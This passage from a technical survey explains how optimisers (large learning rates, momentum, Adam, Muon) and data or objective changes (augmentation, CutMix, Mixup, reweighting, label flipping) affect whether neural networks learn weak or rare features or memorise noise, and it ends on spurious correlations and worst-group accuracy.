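Let the strong feature have norm a₁ and the weak one a₂. Since φ′(z) = 2z, each step multiplies the overlap with the strong feature by 1 + c·(1 − m), where c = 2η·a₁²/R. The overlap with the weak feature follows the same rule, with c·(a₂/a₁)² in place of c. With a small learning rate, m rises smoothly to 1 and the updates stop. If the weak feature has a fifth of the strong one's norm, its overlap grows by a factor of only 100^(1/25), or about 1.2, while the strong feature's overlap grows 100-fold.

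With a large learning rate, the output m keeps jumping above and below its target of 1. The overlap z with the strong feature stays within a fixed range, so the product (1 − m)·z must average about zero over time. Since z is larger when m is above 1 than when it is below, the errors 1 − m must have a positive average. The upward and downward pushes on the weak feature therefore don't cancel, and a steady push towards it remains.

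For example, if c = 1.236 and the weak feature's contribution is negligible, the output can alternate between 0.5 and 1.309. The errors are then +0.5 and −0.309, which add up to a net push of 0.191 every two steps. A weak feature with a fifth of the strong one's norm gains 0.9% in overlap every two steps, and grows tenfold in about 500 steps. If its norm is only a hundredth of the strong one's, the largest ratio the theorem allows, tenfold growth takes about 200,000 steps.

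Lu and colleagues prove that if the output on examples with the strong feature always stays at least δ from its target, the network's response to the weak feature eventually reaches δ/4 for at least one class. If the learning rate η is below R/(6·a₁²), by contrast, the overlap with the weak feature stays near its starting size, and the network does no better than chance on new examples that lack the strong feature. In their simulation with 16 examples, the network learned the weak feature at η = 1.2 but not at η = 0.1.

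The theorem assumes the oscillation instead of deriving it, and its conditions appear to conflict. In the calculation above, oscillation can persist only if c is above 1, which means η is above R/(2·a₁²). The theorem requires η to be at most 2R/(5·a₁²), which is lower. In the simulation, where R = 8 and a₁ = 2, these bounds are 1.0 and 0.8, so the learning rate of 1.2 was outside the theorem's range. The simulation supports the mechanism but not the theorem's exact conditions.

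The theorem also requires n·SNR² for the weak feature to be at least of order 1, ignoring logarithms. It therefore explains how a network can overcome gradient starvation, but not how the network can learn a feature hidden by much stronger noise. Lu and colleagues expect oscillation to help in that case too. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a learning rate of 0.75 gave a more erratic training loss but higher test accuracy than 0.01. That result fits the theory but doesn't show which additional features the network learned with larger steps.

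### Momentum and sharpness-aware minimisation

Momentum adds up past gradients and uses the total for each step:

G ← β·G + ∇L

w ← w − η·G

*Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) analyses data in which all examples share one feature, but some have a much smaller margin than the rest. Plain gradient descent fits the large-margin examples first. The remaining gradient comes from the small-margin examples, and the network memorises their noise. With momentum, the stored gradients from the large-margin examples keep pushing the filters towards the shared feature, which the paper calls historical feature amplification. In its simulations, both methods reached zero training loss, but momentum gave better accuracy on new small-margin examples.

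The stored gradients fade quickly. At β = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, a gradient keeps 35% of its weight after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. The mechanism also depends on the small-margin examples having the same feature as the other examples. If they contained only a different view, gradients stored along the other examples' view would not help the network classify them.

Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

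W ← W − η·∇L(W + ρ·∇L(W)/‖∇L(W)‖)

A calculation for a single training example suggests how this could reduce memorisation. Suppose a ReLU filter responds to both the feature patch a·v and the noise patch ξ. The uphill move subtracts a multiple of a·v + ξ from the filter, which lowers its overlap with the noise (s/a)² times as much as its overlap with the feature. If a = 1, s = 2 and the overlaps start at 0.01 with the feature and 0.02 with the noise, moving the filter by 0.02 reduces them to 0.001 and −0.016. The ReLU then has zero slope on the noise patch, so the update adds only the feature to the filter. In a large batch the effect could reverse, because the examples share the feature and the uphill move then points mostly along it.

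### Noise added for privacy

Differentially private gradient descent adds random noise to each gradient, so that the trained network reveals little about any single example:

w ← w − η·(∇L + b)

Here b is a new Gaussian vector at every step, with standard deviation σ_b in each entry. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to the model of Cao and colleagues, with one feature and one noise patch. Their activation behaves like z^q up to a small threshold κ and has slope 1 above it.

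In ordinary training at a low SNR, the overlap with the feature stays on the flat part of the activation while the network memorises the noise patches. Adding gradient noise makes the filters move randomly, which changes their overlap with the feature by about η·σ_b·a·√t after t steps. Once a filter's overlap passes κ, the activation's slope is 1, and the filter learns the feature as quickly as a ReLU filter would. The overlaps with the noise patches pass κ in the same way, so the network learns the feature and memorises noise at the same time.

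Up to constants and logarithms, ordinary gradient descent fails when n·SNR^q is below 1, while private gradient descent succeeds when n·SNR² is above 1. For n = 1,000 and q = 3, both conditions hold at an SNR between about 0.03 and 0.1. Shi and colleagues prove that in this regime ordinary training has a test error of at least 11%, while private training that stops early has a test error of at most 1%.

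The simulations used 1,000 examples with d = 2,000. At an SNR of 0.22, ordinary and private training both classified new examples almost perfectly. At 0.075, accuracy was 95% for ordinary training and 100% for private training. At 0.045, it was 75% for ordinary training and 95% for private training.

Privacy noise may not be necessary for this gain. Under Kou and colleagues' threshold, a plain ReLU network can learn the feature when n·d·SNR⁴ is large. This quantity is 8 in the hardest simulation, so changing the activation might have helped as much as adding noise. The privacy guarantee also weakens in proportion to 1/SNR⁴, so it is weakest on the data where the method helps most. Shi and colleagues cite another analysis by Ding and colleagues, in which private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training.

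### Adam on sparse noise

Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives every weight its own step size. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

M ← β₁·M + (1 − β₁)·∇L

U ← β₂·U + (1 − β₂)·(∇L)²

w ← w − η·M/√U

Adam computes the update for each weight separately. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the ratio M/√U is +1 or −1, so the weight moves by η however small the gradient is. Setting β₁ and β₂ to zero turns Adam into sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Theorists often study sign descent because it is simpler.

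*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) constructs data on which Adam fails and gradient descent succeeds. The feature occupies a single entry of its patch and has norm 1. The noise patch has a slightly smaller norm, spread over several randomly chosen entries. It also contains a faint copy of the feature with the wrong sign, −α·y·v.

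When gradient descent adds a patch to a filter, the filter's overlap with that patch rises by the sum of the patch's squared entries. With sign descent, the overlap rises by the sum of the entries' absolute values. Suppose the feature has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the noise patch has norm 0.5, spread over 100 entries. Both sums are 1 for the feature, but for the noise the sum of squares is 0.25 and the sum of absolute values is about 4. Gradient descent also divides each noise patch's contribution by n, the number of training examples, because the patch occurs in only one example. Sign descent does not, because noise patches from different examples almost never share an entry, and even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

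Under Adam, the network therefore memorises the noise patches first, and its filters come to respond strongly to everything in them, including the reversed copy of the feature. With q = 3 and α = 0.1, the push in the wrong direction along v exceeds the push in the correct direction once the filters' overlap with the noise is about three times their overlap with the feature. Zou and colleagues prove that both optimisers reach zero training error, but gradient descent has a test error near zero, while Adam's is about one half, no better than guessing.

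Weight decay does not remove the difference between the two optimisers' solutions in these networks. In a convex problem, such as training a linear model with the logistic loss, any amount of weight decay leaves only one solution, and both optimisers find it. In two-layer networks, the solution each optimiser finds depends on what the network learned early in training, before weight decay had much effect.

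### Adam on simple and complex features

Four years later, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached an almost opposite conclusion in *The Rich and the Simple*. In their data, the first and second coordinates are noisy versions of the simple and complex numbers from the previous section. For class +1, the second coordinate is near either +μ or −μ. Because both coordinates are noisy, the best classifier uses both and has a bent boundary.

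The model is a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed second layer. A filter that leans slightly towards +μ responds more to the cluster there than to the one at −μ, so its gradient along the second coordinate is not zero. Under gradient descent this gradient is too small to have much effect, and every filter ends up pointing along the first coordinate. Sign descent changes both of a filter's weights at the same speed, so the filters for class +1 end up at 45 degrees to the first coordinate, some on each side, and the decision boundary bends.

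The effect on accuracy was small in their simulations with 5,000 examples. Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on new examples, and 0.6 points when the clusters were closer together.

The gains were larger when the simple feature became misleading at test time. In one task, the network had to distinguish images of the digit 0 from those of 1 and 2, and a coloured patch in the corner also indicated the class. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. In another task, they joined images of digits to photographs of cars or trucks. The digit agreed with the label 95% of the time, and the photograph always did. The table shows percentage accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of test images.

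| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Digit replaced by black | 1.7 | 20.6 |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.0 | 84.7 |

Neither network classified this group well with its original final layer. The last row shows that even the SGD network had learned a good deal about the photographs, but its final layer gave much more weight to the digits. The Adam network learned better features and its final layer used them better, though still not nearly well enough.

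### Reconciling the two results on Adam

In both models, Adam speeds up learning along entries where the gradient is small. These entries contain noise from individual training examples in the data of Zou and colleagues, but a useful feature in the data of Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues.

The size of the training set also matters. The 2025 theorems assume infinitely many examples, so memorisation cannot help, and the main ones include no pure-noise coordinates. They also use a linear loss, which gives every example the same weight throughout training, so gradient starvation does not occur. The 2021 theorem assumes a finite training set in a high dimension, where memorising is easy. When Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues raised the dimension from 2 to 20 by adding noise coordinates, Adam's advantage fell from 0.6 to 0.2 points. They also halved the number of filters, so the extra noise may not be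 the only cause.

Adam's behaviour also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a feature of norm 1 is spread evenly over 100 entries, its absolute values add up to 10, compared with 1 if it occupies a single entry. If the noise patches used the same 100 entries, the averaged gradient there would mostly have the sign of the feature, because all the examples share it. The 2021 failure therefore depends on the feature being sparser than the noise. Zou and colleagues suggest that their patches represent the output of an intermediate layer, which is often sparse. They also show that the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, look noisier after training with Adam on CIFAR-10, but this does not directly test the sparsity assumption.

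### Muon and spectral descent

Muon also makes the parts of an update more equal, but it works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any gradient matrix has a singular value decomposition

G = A·Λ·Bᵀ

in which Λ lists the strengths of the matrix's separate directions. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, a step called orthogonalisation:

W ← W − η·A·Bᵀ

Muon uses a fast approximation to orthogonalise the gradient matrix after applying momentum. Spectral descent, the version used in most theorems, uses the exact singular value decomposition and no momentum. Rotating the input changes Adam's behaviour but not that of spectral descent, which works with the singular directions of the gradient matrix.

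Spectral descent grows all modes of a two-layer linear network at the same rate, whereas gradient descent learns the strong modes first. Under spectral descent from a very small initialisation, each mode grows as t² until it reaches its final value λ. Weak modes have a smaller λ, so they reach it sooner.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, applied this to classes of unequal frequency. In their linear model, each class has its own mean vector, the means are orthogonal with equal norm, and every input has added Gaussian noise. The frequency of a class sets the strength of its direction. In one example, three classes have frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When gradient descent has learned 95% of the direction for the most common class, it has learned 79% of the direction for the rarest. When spectral descent has finished learning the direction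 for the rarest class, it has learned 77% of the direction for the most common.

If the rarest class is rare enough, spectral descent provably has a lower loss on it than gradient descent, and this advantage grows at least in proportion to time until spectral descent has learned the class. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length does not give gradient descent the same benefit. But both methods eventually reach the same solution, so in this model the advantage exists only if training stops early. The theorems assume unlimited data, which rules out memorisation.

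Their results on real data are consistent with this for the early part of training. In one experiment, colour matched the digit's class in 99% of training images, and colour accounted for the strongest directions in the data while the digit's shape accounted for weaker ones. Muon improved accuracy on the images with unusual colours much earlier than the corresponding versions of gradient descent and sign descent did. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some classes 20 times as common as others, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes and about as accurate on the common ones.

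Language is a natural test because a few words are very common and most are rare. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short stories, and measured accuracy separately for frequent and rare tokens. Muon improved faster than SGD and Adam on both. On joined images, however, Muon and Adam ended up about equal, and on a task with pairs of sentences Adam was better. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss had a stronger effect than using Muon, but it requires knowing which classes or groups are rare.

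### Small batches and Muon

Modes grow equally under spectral descent only when the gradients are exact. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that small-batch noise partly restores the order of gradient descent, which learns strong features first.

In this model, full-batch spectral descent uses only the sign of the gap λ − θ between a mode's final value λ and its current value θ. Small batches add random noise to the gap before the sign is taken. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a mode with a gap of 1 gets a positive sign only slightly more often than a negative one, so its sign averages 0.08. For a mode with a gap of 2, the average is 0.16. The average step is therefore roughly proportional to the gap, whereas without noise both modes would take steps of the same size.

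The table compares a strong mode (λ = 2) and a weak mode (λ = 1) in a two-layer linear network, both starting at 0.001. The last column is the time the weak mode takes to reach half its final value, divided by the time the strong mode takes. The growth rates omit constants.

| Method | Growth rate of θ | Weak mode's time relative to the strong one's |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ·(λ − θ) | 1.8 |
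| Spectral descent, full batch | √θ until θ = λ | 0.7 |
| Spectral descent, very noisy batches | √θ·(λ − θ) | 1.4 |

The separation under noisy spectral descent increases with depth, and in the limit of infinite depth the growth rate becomes θ·(λ − θ), the same as for gradient descent in a two-layer network. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that its variance falls in proportion to the loss. But Jacobs and Burkholz point out that real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions.

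For larger networks, they measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. Vision transformers trained with Muon on ImageNet had a lower effective rank with smaller batches. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when they raised the learning rate in proportion. The direction of the change supports the theory, but effective rank cannot show which features a network has learned, or in what order.

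### Equal speed and shared structure

Learning strong features first can help a network find structure shared by several tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a routing task for a linear network. The task has seven input sources and seven output destinations, and the network must apply the same mapping from four items to four vectors for every source-destination pair. Each source encodes the items differently and has its own input layer, each destination has its own output layer, and all share one hidden layer. The network is trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs.

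The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent fitted the training combinations equally well, but only the SGD-trained network gave the correct outputs for the 35 combinations it had not seen. Under gradient descent, every combination contributes to the gradient for a shared solution, so that solution grows faster than separate solutions for each combination. Spectral descent removes this advantage by orthogonalising the update. The hidden layer had an effective rank of about four, the number of items in the task, after training with SGD, and a much higher one after spectral descent.

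They found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the transformer could continue sequences with steps of −2 if they had trained it with SGD, but not with Muon or Adam. But SGD also failed when they used the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual fully connected layers, all of which are standard in language models.

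### Equal speed and spurious features

Equal learning speeds can also increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature. In the experiment with handwritten digits and one bright pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues tested the trained networks on images where the pixel and the digit indicated different classes. With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD usually predicted the digit's class, while the one trained with Muon usually predicted the pixel's. Adam also did worse than SGD, contrary to the pattern in *The Rich and the Simple*.

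A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer of either network could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly. Both networks had therefore learned both features, and the optimiser had changed how strongly they used each one. Each batch contained only 64 images, but the resulting noise did not make Muon balance the two features the way SGD did.

Making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking, because SGD then learned the pixel first and Muon relied more on the digit than SGD did. The ranking also reversed when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues compared the optimisers at the point in training where each did best on images without a helpful pixel. Someone with only the original training data could not identify that point.

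Learning weak features faster therefore helps only when those features are the useful ones. The digit was the weak feature when the spurious pixel was bright, but the pixel itself was the weak feature when it was dim.

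## Changing the examples, labels or training objective

A change to the training data, unlike a change of optimiser, can target particular features. For example, someone who knows that a flipped photograph of a cow still shows a cow can add flipped copies. Changes to the data, labels or loss can alter how often a feature occurs, how fast the network memorises the noise beside it, or how quickly the example weights fall.

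### Making rare views common

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. In Shen and colleagues' theorem, every example contains one of K views, and K − 1 transformations turn each view into the others. Adding all the transformed copies to the n original examples gives nK examples, in which each view occurs exactly n times. A view's count n_k therefore rises from p·n to n, and the view passes the cut-off if n·SNR^q is above 1.

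In the earlier example with q = 3, an SNR of 0.2 and 10,000 training examples, n_k·SNR³ was 0.8 for a view that appeared in 1% of the examples. If that view is a left-facing cow and all the other photographs show right-facing cows, adding a flipped copy of every photograph raises n_k·SNR³ to 80.

When a network trained without augmentation first fits all its training examples with a sizeable margin, it still does no better than chance on the rare views. If it is trained with augmentation, its error at the corresponding point tends to zero as the dimension d grows.

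This result assumes that the noise patch in each transformed copy is new and nearly orthogonal to the original patch. If the copies kept their noise patches unchanged, each patch would occur K times, and n·SNR^q would have to exceed K instead of 1. The theorem also requires transformations that turn one view exactly into another. Flipping an image turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no simple transformation turns a dog's face into its tail.

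Shen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of them independent photographs and the rest altered copies. When at least half were independent, a copy raised test accuracy nearly as much as a new photograph did. Each photograph then had at most one copy, which they consider too few for the network to learn a general invariance to shifts and flips. But the network might still learn some invariance from 25,000 pairs, so the experiment does not rule out the older explanation that augmentation helps by teaching invariance.

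### Spreading out a spurious feature

Augmentation can also make a feature rarer. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues added a fixed row of random pixels to some CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, at a different height for each class (for example, height 9 out of 32 for cats and 22 for dogs). The test images didn't have this row. In one version of training, the researchers randomly moved the row up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data and changed nothing else.

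This small shift improved test accuracy, even though the row indicated the class as reliably as before, since it stayed in the upper half of the cat images and the lower half of the dog images. The shift may have helped because it spreads the row over five heights, each with a fifth of the original frequency. If the network treats each height as a separate feature, then by the growth law it takes five times as long to learn any of them.

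Random cropping, a standard augmentation, moves the row together with the rest of the image. It sometimes gave even higher accuracy, perhaps because it also shifted useful features, which made their rarer positions more common.

### Cutting patches out

Cutout blanks out random parts of each training image. CutMix pastes parts of one image into another and mixes the two labels in the same proportion. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) compares both with ordinary training on a two-class data model, where each example has one feature patch of norm 1, one patch of strong noise and several patches of weaker noise. The features are common, rare or extremely rare.

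Their activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which also has a positive slope for negative inputs. In early training, the learning speed is therefore roughly proportional to n_k for a feature and to s² for a noise patch. They assume that common features are learned fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise, and extremely rare features.

| Training | Features learned | Error on new examples |
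|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Common | Half the total frequency of the rare and extremely rare features |
| Cutout | Common and rare | Half the total frequency of the extremely rare features |
| CutMix | All | Close to zero |

Under ordinary training, the network memorises the strong noise in the examples with rare features. On a new example with a rare feature, it responds slightly to that feature but more strongly to a faint trace of a common feature, from a randomly chosen class, in the strong noise patch. This failure persists through further training, up to a very large number of steps, which is a stronger result than Shen and colleagues obtained.

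If Cutout blanks two of an example's eight patches, 21% of the copies lose the strong noise but keep the feature. The network cannot classify these copies by memorising the strong noise, so they keep high weights in the gradient until it learns the rare feature. If the feature is extremely rare, however, the network first memorises the five patches of weak noise left in each of these copies.

CutMix gives an image made of half a cat and half a dog a mixed label, so the loss rises again if the output moves too far towards either class. The weights on such examples therefore can't simply shrink as the margin grows. If the network ignored a rare feature, moving the patch containing it from one image to another would change the mixed label but not the output.

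Oh and Yun prove that the CutMix loss is lowest when every patch from the training examples of a class contributes the same amount to the output, whether the patch contains a common feature, an extremely rare feature or pure noise. Gradient descent gets close to this minimum, so the network learns every feature and memorises every noise patch. The memorised noise does no harm in their model, because the noise in new examples points in other directions, but they warn that it could lower accuracy in practice.

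They also ran a simulation with 300 examples in which the features had frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5% within each class. Each method learned the features that the theorems predict. The speeds were about 120, 22 and 8 for the three features, 125 for the strong noise and 45 for the weak noise, which is not the assumed order. The results may therefore hold in more cases than the proofs cover.

### Averaging whole examples

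Mixup averages two whole examples and their labels, usually in random proportions. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses the version that always mixes them equally. It uses a simplified form of Allen-Zhu and Li's data, with many classes and two views per class. Every example contains both views, with strengths that vary but always add up to the same total.

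A view counts as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after the other view is replaced by zeros. Ordinary training learns exactly one view in almost every class, while Midpoint Mixup learns both in every class.

A linear model shows why. Suppose each example contains its class's first view with strength β and its second with strength 1 − β, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the model responds only to first views, with a factor of 20. Mixing equal parts of an example with β = 0.9 and one from another class with β = 0.1 gives outputs of 9 and 1 for the two classes. The model then assigns them probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.0003, while the mixed label is 0.5 for each. If the model instead responds to both views with a factor of 20, both outputs are 10 for any β, and the probabilities match the label.

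The mixed examples therefore keep pushing the model towards the view it has learned less well. For the linear model with K classes, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this push is at least of order 1/K² once the gap between the two responses exceeds log K. Under ordinary training, the push shrinks towards zero as the gap widens.

The argument requires the strengths to vary between examples. If β were 0.5 in every example, a model that responded only to first views would also give equal outputs on every mixed example, so Midpoint Mixup would not train it to use the second view. Because every example contains both views, learning the second view improves accuracy only on new data in which the first view can be missing.

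To test this, they attached to each training image a second image from a different class, chosen once for each original class. They scaled the two images by random factors that added up to 1, and replaced the attached image with zeros at test time. The table shows a ResNet-18's test error in per cent.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.6 | 27.8 | 69.3 |
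| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Mixup with random proportions | 9.7 | 18.5 | 53.4 |

The gain from Midpoint Mixup on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, is about as large as the variation between runs. The other gains are clearer, but Mixup also tends to improve accuracy on unmodified images, so these gains may not all come from learning the original image as a second view.

According to Oh and Yun, a 2023 analysis by Zou and colleagues found that Mixup can also learn rarer features than ordinary training does when the data has strong noise, and that this benefit arises early in training. CutMix's benefit for extremely rare features arises late, as the network nears the minimum of the loss.

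### Reweighting rare classes

Reweighting multiplies the loss on examples from rare classes by a constant. It often helps early in training but makes little difference if training continues long enough. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains this with a model in which each training example has its own trainable vector and a trainable matrix maps these vectors to outputs. With the squared loss, this model is a two-layer linear network, so it learns strong modes first.

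Half the classes are majority classes with n₁ examples each, and the other half are minority classes with n₂ each. The modes are the distinctions that the network has to learn, and a mode of strength λ takes a time proportional to 1/λ to learn. The strength is √n₁ for distinctions between majority classes, √n₂ for distinctions between minority classes, and √((n₁ + n₂)/2) for the distinction between the two groups.

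The analysis uses weights proportional to 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₂, which cancel the differences in λ almost exactly. Weights proportional to 1/n₁ and 1/n₂ would overcorrect in this model, and the network would learn to tell the minority classes apart first. The table gives learning times relative to the time the network takes to distinguish the majority classes from each other.

| Training | n₁/n₂ | Majorities from minorities | Minorities from each other |
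|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Reweighted | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Reweighted | 100 | 1.3 | 1 |

The advantage disappears at the end because the network can fit every label exactly. The error on each example is then zero, so a larger weight has no effect. With the logistic loss, the advantage fades more slowly. At large margins, multiplying an example's loss by 10 has the same effect on its gradient as lowering its margin by ln 10, or 2.3. This reduction is large when margins are around 2, but it matters less as they grow.

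Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the early effect of reweighting in a small convolutional network trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the majority classes by step 40 and the minority classes only at step 183. With reweighting, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The choice of digits also mattered, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3.

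Their model cannot show whether the network learns a feature or memorises, because each example's vector can change independently of the others. The patch model suggests that reweighting alone cannot lift a rare view above the cut-off. Giving ten times the weight to examples with a rare view speeds up the learning of that view tenfold, but it speeds up the memorisation of their noise patches by the same factor, so n_k·SNR^q does not change. Augmentation can lift a rare view above the cut-off because the augmented copies contain new noise.

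### Flipping labels at random

Label-noise training slows memorisation directly. At every step, it flips each training label with a small probability, so a label that is wrong at one step is usually correct again at the next. Huang and colleagues analyse this method on data with one feature and one noise patch per example, with q = 2 and n·SNR² well below 1. Suppose that the flip probability is 10%:

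1. At first, the overlaps with the feature and with the noise patches all grow exponentially. The noise overlaps grow faster because s²/n is larger than a².
2. The network memorises the examples. In ordinary training, the example weights would now fall towards zero and the feature would stop growing.
3. With random flips, a correct label pushes the margin up with a force equal to the example weight g, and a flipped label pushes it down with force 1 − g. The forces balance on average at g = 0.1, so the margin hovers around 2.2 instead of growing.
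4. The overlap with the feature continues to grow until it is large enough to classify new examples.

The upward and downward pushes on an overlap nearly cancel. With q = 2, each update multiplies the overlap by some factor. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value, so a noise overlap can stay within a fixed range only if the upward pushes slightly outweigh the downward ones. The feature receives the pushes from all the examples at once, so individual flips largely average out, but the small upward surplus remains. The large learning rates studied by Lu and colleagues help a weak feature in a similar way.

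Huang and colleagues prove that the training loss stays constant while the test error falls to at most 2·exp(−C·d/n²) for some constant C. This bound is small only when d is much larger than n². Reaching this test error takes about 1/(n·SNR²) times as long as ordinary training takes to fit the training set. The result also requires the flip probability to be below a fixed constant and above roughly log d/√(R·n).

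The calculation above implies that the surplus shrinks as the learning rate does, so very small steps should bring almost no benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the learning rate but no lower one.

Their simulation used fairly large steps, 200 examples and an SNR of about 0.09. Ordinary training brought the training loss close to zero but did poorly on new examples. With 10% of labels flipped at each step, the loss oscillated around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. They also trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 images with noise added to the fine detail. Label flipping improved test accuracy, and the improvement was larger when the image noise was stronger.

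### Predicting added noise

A diffusion model learns to generate data by predicting the random noise added to its training inputs. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang et al., 2025) compares this objective with classification on the same data, where each example has one feature patch and one noise patch. Both networks have two layers and a quadratic activation, and the diffusion network uses the same weights in both layers.

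Each training step multiplies the classifier's overlaps with the feature and the noise patches, so a modest difference in growth rates becomes a large difference in size. For example, if n·SNR² is 0.5 and both overlaps start at 0.001, the overlap with the feature is only about 0.03 when the overlap with the noise reaches 1. The outcome switches sharply over a range of n·SNR² around 1. Above this range, the classifier learns the feature and hardly any noise, while below it, the classifier learns the noise and hardly any of the feature.

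In the diffusion model, each early step adds a fixed amount to an overlap, whatever its current size. This amount is proportional to a² for the feature and to s²/n for a noise patch, so the ratio of the feature overlap to the noise overlap soon settles near n·SNR². In the example, this ratio would be about 0.5. Han and colleagues prove that training can reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, with a ratio of this order.

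They found the same contrast in images of the digits 0 and 1, each joined to an image of pure noise. When they made the digits faint, a classifier trained on 100 such images relied mainly on the noise. The diffusion model could reconstruct both the digit and the noise, so balanced learning also means memorising some noise.

The objective may not be the only reason for the balance. Kou and colleagues' ReLU classifier also learns both parts, in a ratio of order n·SNR². Han and colleagues expect diffusion models can also learn features that are rare or small compared with others, but they have not proved this, and their data contain no such features.

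### Learning without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabeled inputs. One approach trains the network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. The network can meet this objective even if all its neurons learn the same strong feature. In practice, adding a small layer called a prediction head to the branch that processes one of the versions largely prevents this.

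*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) proves how this can happen. Each example contains either a strong feature v1 or a weak feature v2 in several patches, and noise in the rest. The two versions of an example keep different patches, so the network cannot make their outputs agree by memorising noise. The activation is z³, and the outputs are rescaled to a fixed variance.

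Without a prediction head, every neuron learns v1. More neurons do not help, as long as their number is well below the ratio of the two features' strengths. With a head and two neurons, one neuron learns v1 and the other learns v2:

1. The first neuron learns v1, while the second has learned almost nothing.
2. The head mixes some of the first neuron's output into the second output of its own branch. This output now responds to v1 without the second neuron having learned it.
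3. Because of the rescaling, the second neuron's gradient along each feature is multiplied by the amount of the other feature already in that output. The output contains much v1 and little v2, so the neuron learns v2 faster than v1.
4. Once both features are learned, the mixing fades away.

The third step also requires training to treat the output of the branch without the head as a fixed target. Otherwise, the gradient through that branch would push the second neuron towards v1.

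Wen and Li trained networks on three photograph datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, using a head that initially did no mixing. The learned representations gave about the same classification accuracy as those from networks with standard heads. The mixing rose and then fell during training, as the theory predicts, although it did not always return to zero. These measurements support the proposed sequence of events but do not show which features the head helped the networks learn.

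## What missing features cost on new data

A network that has missed a view makes mistakes mainly on examples that contain none of the views it has learned. If such examples are rare in the test set, it scores almost as well as a network that has learned every view. The gap in accuracy grows as these examples become more common.

### A change in proportions

Suppose a network trained on the 80/10/10 data has learned one view of each class, so it misclassifies the 10% of examples that contain only the other view. If half the examples in a new data set contain only a view it hasn't learned, its error rises from 10% to 50%, even though the views themselves are the same. This could happen if the network had learned to detect cars by their wheels and the new photographs mostly showed cars from the front. A network that had learned all four views would make no errors on either data set.

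A missing view is harder to notice when it is rare. If only 1% of the original examples depend on it, a test set of 1,000 contains about ten such examples. The network scores about 99% on that test, but its error on the changed data is still 50%. Shen and colleagues point out that a network that learns all the views is more accurate on the original distribution and also robust to changes in how common each view is.

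A common measure of this risk is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test set into groups, for example by class and background, and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy if only the groups' proportions change.

### Absent and unused features

A network can learn a feature and still have low worst-group accuracy. Suppose a network classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. One unit in its last hidden layer gives +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another gives +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the final layer multiplies the bird unit by 1 and the background unit by 3, the output for a waterbird on land is 1 − 3 = −2, so the network wrongly predicts a landbird. Swapping the two weights would correct the mistake, but no choice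 of final weights could help if no unit responded to the bird.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this difference as a test. They trained networks normally, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on held-out data in which all groups were equally common. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after this retraining. The overall figures weight each group by its share of the training data.

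| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
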